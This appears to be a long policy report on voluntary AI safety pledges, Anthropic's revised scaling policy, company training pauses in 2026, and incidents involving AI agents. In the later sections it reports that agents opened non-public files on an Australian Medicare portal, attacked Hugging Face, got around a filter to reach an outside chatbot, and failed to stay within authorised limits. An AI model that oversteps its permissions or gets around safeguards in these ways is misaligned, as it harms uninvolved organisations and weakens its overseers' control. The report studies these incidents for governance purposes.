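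Companies scored worst on model-weight security. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but 17% fits its other figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, which leaves one each for Google and Amazon. All the companies together earned 8 of a possible 48 points. Some of those with zero rarely train their own models, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Still, a lapse could do great harm abroad, because a thief can run stolen weights in any country, beyond the reach of the developer and its government.

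Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government. They got it for agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. A company could therefore earn the point without telling any other government about a danger.

### What the scores can show

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on how to apply safety frameworks, which may have helped its members. Membership was also the main way to earn the point for sharing information on risks, but that point adds only about 3 percentage points to a company's score, so it explains little of the gap.

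The forum's members may have been more careful, or better at documenting what they did, before they joined. Similarly, the study found that companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the promises. If so, the scores partly reflect what companies were already doing when they signed.

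Relying on public documents can also make a company look worse or better than it is. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence, so a company may have scored zero only because it published none. The researchers also took companies' own accounts at face value and gave credit for any constructive step. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

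Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* found a similar pattern in 2024, when she asked the seven original signatories what they had done and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her work, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information. The Future of Life Institute grades developers in its AI Safety Index by asking a panel of experts to judge the evidence. No company got more than a C+ in either of the 2025 editions. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and chooses what the panel assesses, so its grades deserve the same caution as figures from an industry lobby.

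None of these exercises can show whether a pledge changed what a company did. King and Lenox could compare the emissions of chemical plants inside and outside Responsible Care, before and after it began, but nobody has comparable figures for the safety of AI models. As a modest improvement, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing that lists what it has done to meet each promise. They also want promises to specify what evidence would count as success, and to fit the company making them; a promise to protect model weights, for example, means little from a company that has none.

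### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit, drew companies from more countries. The original 16 signatories included Zhipu AI of China, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, as well as the leading American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of severe risk the company would find intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

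The companies chose these thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments where appropriate. Countries that hosted no frontier developer had no say in how much risk was too much, although their people would bear some of that risk. As in 2023, a company that broke its promise would face only bad publicity.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or revised frameworks at any time in 2025, so its count does not show how many signatories met the February deadline. Whether a company published a framework on time is easy to check, but publication does not prove that the company is careful. A company could meet the deadline with thresholds so high or so vague that no model would ever cross them.

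### The text of the 2026 Accord

The Accord came after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and after several AI executives had called for slower development. On 29 September, President Trump signed a one-page document with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and Elon Musk's xAI, which some accounts list as SpaceX. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company promises to:

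1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended;
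4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law, and said they would carry them out in any case.

This pledge is better than its predecessors in some respects. It covers training as well as release, which is important because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. The promise about hacking is clear enough for an outsider to recognise a breach, such as a company's model breaking into a hospital's computers. The board committee makes a few named people responsible for safety, so they would find it harder to claim later that nobody had told them about a problem.

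The outside audit is the biggest addition, but its value depends on what the auditor checks. Auditors will assess whether controls work "as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. The chemical industry's auditors also worked from goals that each company had chosen, and their audits had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. Two companies with very different levels of safety could therefore both pass their audits.

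Regular meetings between the companies could produce a common standard. However, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Antitrust law could make AI companies as reluctant to punish one another as the chemical companies were.

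None of the four steps requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or send them to a government, so outsiders may know that an audit took place without knowing the result. The steps also do not mention protecting model weights, on which Meta and Nvidia, two of the Accord's signatories, had scored zero under the 2023 commitments.

### Why the administration preferred a pledge

The administration's main argument is that too much regulation could weaken the United States in its competition with China, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump chose in October to lead federal AI policy, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's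 preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump is less worried about the technology than some of the executives who signed with him. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, gives a more detailed defence in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It argues that rules written in advance tend to be too prescriptive and can harm innovation, whereas companies can change their own controls as models improve. Companies can also choose a skilled auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, the audits would help a court decide whether the company had been negligent or had faced a danger nobody had foreseen.

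The think tank also thinks the Accord can be enforced to some extent. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that the document includes no consequence for ignoring it, and Trump himself calls it "morally binding". But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that publicly promises an independent audit and never arranges one might be breaking the law.

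That threat would work best against a company that did nothing. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", given that two researchers who studied the 2023 promises at first disagreed about a quarter of the cases. The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps to lead the president's AI task force, and a future chairman may have different priorities. Even a supporter, the Cato Institute, complains that the Accord gives companies no idea when or on what grounds the government may step in.

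### What critics would add

In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written shortly before the Accord, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a broader argument against relying on companies. He wants to ensure that AI developers make decisions in the public interest. The Accord would not ensure this even if every company kept it. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as the company intended, but someone outside the company would need to decide whether it was accepting too much risk on everyone else's behalf.

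The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) accepts the Accord as a starting point, but argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. American nuclear power already works this way. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, takes a similar view in *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). He writes that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust require collaboration with the government and others.

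The companies that auditors examine are also their customers. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in the autumn that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. CalMatters reported his remarks in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The pressure could be considerable when there are so few frontier developers that losing one means losing a large part of an auditor's work.

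In November, a panel of experts convened by Gavin Newsom, California's governor, proposed that the state license auditors and be able to revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies, so that auditors wouldn't have to please developers to get more work. The panel also recommended that officials be able to shut down a dangerous AI system if its developer refuses to act, and that developers report serious safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

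These are only recommendations, but some states already have binding rules. According to Crowell & Moring, state laws now require transparency plans, critical incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act includes many of the Accord's principles. Such a law would add a penalty and bind every developer in the country, including those that never signed the Accord. It would also lose some of the flexibility that the Accord's supporters value, because only Congress or a regulator could change an outdated rule.

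### Developers and people outside the Accord

The Accord refers to "every company" that trains and deploys frontier models, but only six signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although both had signed the 2023 commitments and were members of the Frontier Model Forum. All six signatories are based in the United States, whereas the Seoul commitments had signatories in Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere have signed a separate declaration, the Paris Call, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

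Many more companies deploy frontier models than train them. A bank or software firm may connect another company's model to its own systems and give it new powers. Crowell & Moring doubts whether such firms will adopt the Accord. An audit of the developer might miss a danger that a customer had introduced.

The Accord protects people outside the United States mainly as a by-product. If better controls stop an American model from hacking into other systems, hospitals in Brazil benefit as much as hospitals in Ohio, and no government has to negotiate for it. The benefit could be large because the signatories include several of the most capable developers. The common text may also ease pressure from rivals, since a company that would gladly pay for an audit if its competitors did the same can now see whether they have hired an auditor.

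But foreigners cannot enforce these commitments. The internal team, the auditor and the board committee all report within the company. If a model breaks into a computer system in Brazil, the Accord does not require the developer to tell the Brazilian government or help the victim. A foreign government that wants stronger safeguards can ask only the company or the White House.

### Implementation after September 2026

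On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Clayton that has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Events almost immediately pushed it towards a more active role. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August, after a practice version of the form failed to load. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

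The task force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. It would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to report breaches and hacks to federal officials. The next day, three government agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for such incidents.

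Clayton said on 17 October that Americans wanted to see the government as "the cop on the beat", and that the task force was considering making incident reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). That is quite different from the "self-policing" that Trump had praised less than three weeks earlier. But the reports would go to American officials, so an affected country would still depend on those officials to pass on a warning.

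The Accord itself had no timetable until 3 December, when administration officials met the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that the White House announced:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
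| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check, because by January anyone can ask a company whether it has hired an auditor and who the auditor is. But the auditor may start a month before the company has minimum standards to audit, and the board committee may review compliance on the day those standards are due. The first reviews are therefore unlikely to reveal much about how well the controls work. The White House announced no penalty for missing a date.

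Congress could still replace the Accord with law. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November's midterm elections. Wiblin, who favours stronger rules on AI, thinks a bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, which would take four Republicans if every Democrat supported it. Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder. It takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so at least 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives would have to vote against Trump.

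He therefore expects a strong, stand-alone AI law to be difficult to pass, and looks to narrower measures that both parties already like. Congress could require companies to protect model weights from theft by China before they train more powerful models, or tighten controls on exports of advanced chips. There are weaker signs of support for protecting whistleblowers and for making companies report incidents to Congress. Protecting model weights better would make people in other countries safer without any agreement between governments. Reporting incidents to Congress would help them less, unless someone in Washington then warned the countries at risk.

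## Promises to pause that depend on what rivals do

At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI developers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks tolerable. A company that keeps such a promise may have to stop work while its competitors carry on. Anthropic had made a similar promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful company that stopped alone could leave the world less safe. By the end of August, Anthropic and OpenAI had each paused some of their work anyway.

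### Anthropic's promise of 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Its own models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Before training such a model further, Anthropic would need security that criminals were unlikely to defeat, and before releasing it, safeguards that expert testers couldn't get around. If Anthropic fell behind on these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

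The company planned to test each model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that includes improvements in training methods as well as computing power. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that a model would not pass from safe to dangerous between two tests. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

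Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. It allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy. But Anthropic's board could amend the policy at any time, after consulting an outside trust.

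*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), finds that Anthropic soon widened the exception, starting with the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024. By May 2025, the policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if any competitor without equivalent protection passed a danger threshold, or was about to, and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The pause commitment therefore already depended on what rivals did, but the condition was in a footnote and many readers took the promise to be binding.

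Anthropic kept much of the policy while it lasted. It introduced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. On the page where it records changes to the policy, it also admitted to small lapses in 2024, such as finishing a round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026).

### What replaced it in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but it now only recommends security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing a model, even though a stolen model could do damage in any country.

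Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
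- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

The second condition is hard to meet because it covers every relevant competitor. If there are five, and Anthropic has a 90% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it has about a 59% chance of getting it about all five (0.9⁵), assuming the cases are independent. At 70% each, the chance falls to about 17%. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

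Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default has also changed. Its old policy set strict requirements, which it could relax if competitors were careless. Its new policy sets weaker ones, and Anthropic adopts stricter ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows how careful competitors are. In that situation, the old policy required Anthropic to stop if its safeguards fell short, while the new one lets it continue.

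Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. In April 2026 it clarified that it was free to pause even when the policy did not require it. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it added that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. An outsider would find it almost impossible to show that Anthropic had broken that commitment.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

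Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

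In the announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The second reason was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

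The old policy may also have encouraged Anthropic to underestimate its models, since admitting that one had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its latest model could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but said this was becoming hard to rule out. Version 3.0 then dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. The change is consistent with Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous thresholds, but it also looks as if the company moved a limit as it got close to it.

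The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. These outsiders ask why any other developer should keep a promise that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will weaken their policies, since many based them on Anthropic's. They argue that a company that blames a lack of regulation should campaign harder for it.

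Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they think it better for a company to be open about its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't honour. They also welcome Anthropic's new Risk Reports, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models every three to six months and explains its decisions to proceed. But Anthropic writes the reports itself and needs an outside review only in narrow circumstances, though since April its outside trust has been able to request one. Williams and Freund also expect the public to react much less if Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk in a report than if it breaks a promise to pause. The old promise therefore had some value even if Anthropic might not have kept it.

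### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Critics objected to the clause from the start (Fortune, 2025).

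The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what other organisations did.

| Policy | What competitors do | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Create an extreme emergency | May loosen its restrictions after consulting governments |
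| Anthropic, May 2025 | Pass a threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must admit the risk and press for regulation |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | All have strong safeguards | Must delay until its own are at least as good |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, on four conditions |
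| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Do not adopt similar safeguards | May not adopt some of them itself |

OpenAI's clause has the clearest trigger, because outsiders can see when a competitor releases a model. It also requires OpenAI to keep its standards above the careless competitor's, which limits how far they can fall. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves decisions about safeguards to the company's leadership, overseen by a board committee, so OpenAI judges for itself whether an adjustment would make much difference.

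Several companies could make that judgement in good faith and still do harm together. If one careless developer had created a 5% yearly chance of a disaster, and five others each added 0.4 percentage points by relaxing a safeguard, the chance would rise to about 7%, even though each of the five could reasonably call its own contribution small.

These clauses may change. OpenAI has called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was going to revise its safety rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

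### The pauses of August and September 2026

The companies that paused in 2026 did so after failures of their own. In July, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
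| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | No end date |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |

The training that both companies paused in August was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. Neither company stopped everything, and OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run.

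The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a filter meant to restrict its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

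OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. No restart was publicly known by early October, but it is unclear whether training has resumed. OpenAI could meet its own condition without any outsider confirming that the new safeguards worked.

A few days after the pause became public, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding back a finished product is expensive, particularly for a company that plans to go public.

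Rivals do not appear to have joined OpenAI's pause in September. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though it restricted access at first. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, before OpenAI's wider pause became public. These announcements don't prove that either company was taking advantage of OpenAI. Both had presumably prepared them well in advance, and OpenAI had paused to deal with its own failures, without asking anyone to join it.

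The pauses are evidence for self-regulation. Two leading developers stopped valuable work without being legally required to, and Anthropic did so after dropping its general promise to pause. People abroad also benefited, because the agents could not attack their networks while paused. But each company paused after an accident, and each decided for itself when to start again.

### What developers want from one another

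In June 2026, before these pauses, Anthropic said that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. A week later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, both companies were concerned that AI systems would increasingly do AI research themselves. In July, employees of AI developers addressed the speed of development in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

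Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

1. outside evaluators working inside AI companies;
2. coordination within the industry on the pace of progress;
3. global cooperation.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. The first step suits a company acting alone because the company gives up far less than it would by stopping, and competitors gain a reason to believe what it tells them about its safeguards. The second step is legally riskier, because it raises the same antitrust concerns as the Accord's regular meetings.

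Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested three days later that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out, ETV Bharat reported, that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example supports the reasonable argument that a company can fix a problem it finds without holding up everyone else. The argument works best where the company can detect the problem and would suffer from it, and is much weaker where the company doesn't look for problems or the danger falls mainly on other people.

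Some people suspect that leading developers want limits to stay ahead. A freeze on more powerful models would protect the companies that already have the best ones, and Just Security's earlier warning about friendly regulation applies here. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would hold back its next model while competitors released theirs. Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, which would help a start-up with modest ambitions but wouldn't help a challenger if a limit on development kept it from catching up.

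A pause also might not last. Mint gives the counter-argument that the United States and China are each too afraid of falling behind the other. Companies' promises cannot guarantee a lasting pause, because a government could push its developers to continue even if their executives wanted to stop.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Calls for a joint slowdown fit both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, since in both every firm does better if all are careful than if all cut corners. To tell which game firms are in, we need to know whether a firm would still be careful if it were sure its rival would be.

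Anthropic says in its current policy that it would delay if all its relevant competitors had strong safeguards, as a player in an assurance game would. This is weak evidence that it is one, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe that it would match their restraint. Altman's promise to accept embedded evaluators is slightly better evidence, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI lets the evaluators in.

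The August pauses do not fit either game well, because neither company waited for the other. After another accident, a developer could face lawsuits and lose customers and public trust. That risk can make caution the better choice whatever the rival does, just as a large enough fine can.

That explains a pause of a few weeks to repair a dangerous fault. No frontier developer has tried going a year without training new frontier models. That would be a much greater sacrifice, and a company close behind could use the time to overtake. At least some companies are therefore probably in a prisoner's dilemma over long pauses, whereas outside inspection and other precautions that demand little of a company look more like an assurance game.

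Conditional promises can fail in an assurance game too. If every developer adopted Anthropic's current rule, each might wait for proof that the others had strengthened their safeguards, and none would move first, whereas under its 2023 rule they would all have started out careful. One reckless company could also release all the others from a promise that depends on every company's conduct.

Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing proof. American law could require them at every developer in the United States and penalise companies that refused. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have much better information about each other, but American law could not put evaluators inside a company in China. Anthropic's policy recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including how much evidence of safety they require, to avoid a race to the bottom.

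## AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems

The accidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work also harmed organisations that had no say in how either company tested its models. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser) opened non-public files on an Australian government website. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told both organisations what it had done, but told one far sooner than the other.

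### The Medicare portal

During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent went beyond the public features of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the government agency Services Australia runs. Researchers use the portal to look up aggregate figures, but the agent also viewed unpublished statistics and internal file names, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government described the effect on privacy as minor. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

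The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened. The dates below are in Australian time, so the breach is dated 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
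| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells Australia's digital intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute find out |
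| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI did not notice the breach for the first 54 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling Australia. The news took another nine days to pass through the Australian government.

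OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave the same reason at the Sydney hearing but no longer defended it. He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to warn people even when it had only partial information, and to use the right channels so that warnings would reach several parts of a government. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

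OpenAI had other ways to reach the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The company's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks by then, though Altman may not have.

Albanese complained about the delay and the use of a public inbox, but his own officials were not especially quick either. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and nobody told the AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved it. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the agency's agreement. Governments, like companies, may want to keep an embarrassing breach quiet until they are ready to explain it.

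### What Australia could do about it

Australia controlled its own systems, so it could take the portal offline, search its logs and plan to move the data to a newer site. It had much less power over OpenAI, which held the records of what the agent had done, so it relied on the company's cooperation. Services Australia compared OpenAI's description with its own logs to see whether anything was missing, and the intelligence agency helped to arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco.

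Australian law prohibits breaking into computers, and ministers initially asked whether OpenAI had committed a crime. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law. Nobody had formally reported a crime, so the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation, and no court had tested that claim. Hacking laws generally apply to people who mean to get into a system, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant the agent to do so. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that a company should never be able to argue that it "did not know the computer was loaded".

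The review therefore recommended considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm. A developer could be guilty if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable measures to prevent, whatever anyone there intended. The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could test models and impose penalties. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, the government will consider six duties for AI companies, including prompt notification and independent assessment of their models.

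Australia's acceptance of these recommendations did not yet make reporting compulsory, although headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) suggested that it did. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the wording, which is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no duty and sets no start date. Albanese has said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, will require companies to notify the government properly. The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

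### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is based in New York, so American law could cover most of this case, although the company has customers all over the world. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's security team detected it, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's own data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, that the company found evidence on 20 July that its agents had carried out the attack, and that it said so publicly on 21 July. Willison adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login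 details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | OpenAI, in a later review of its records | The victim |
| Time before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 54 days | About a week |
| Time OpenAI then took to tell the victim | At least 29 days | Less than a day |
| Who made the breach public | The victim, 14 days after OpenAI's email | The victim, within days of the attack |

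Hugging Face also showed that a victim can issue a warning before it has all the facts. In its announcement on 16 July, the company mentioned limited internal datasets and login details, and said it was still checking for effects on customers. It later added findings about customers' content and corrected several details, including how long the attack had lasted (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). OpenAI could likewise have told Australia in August that an agent had entered the portal and that the company was still investigating.

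### What the August reports added

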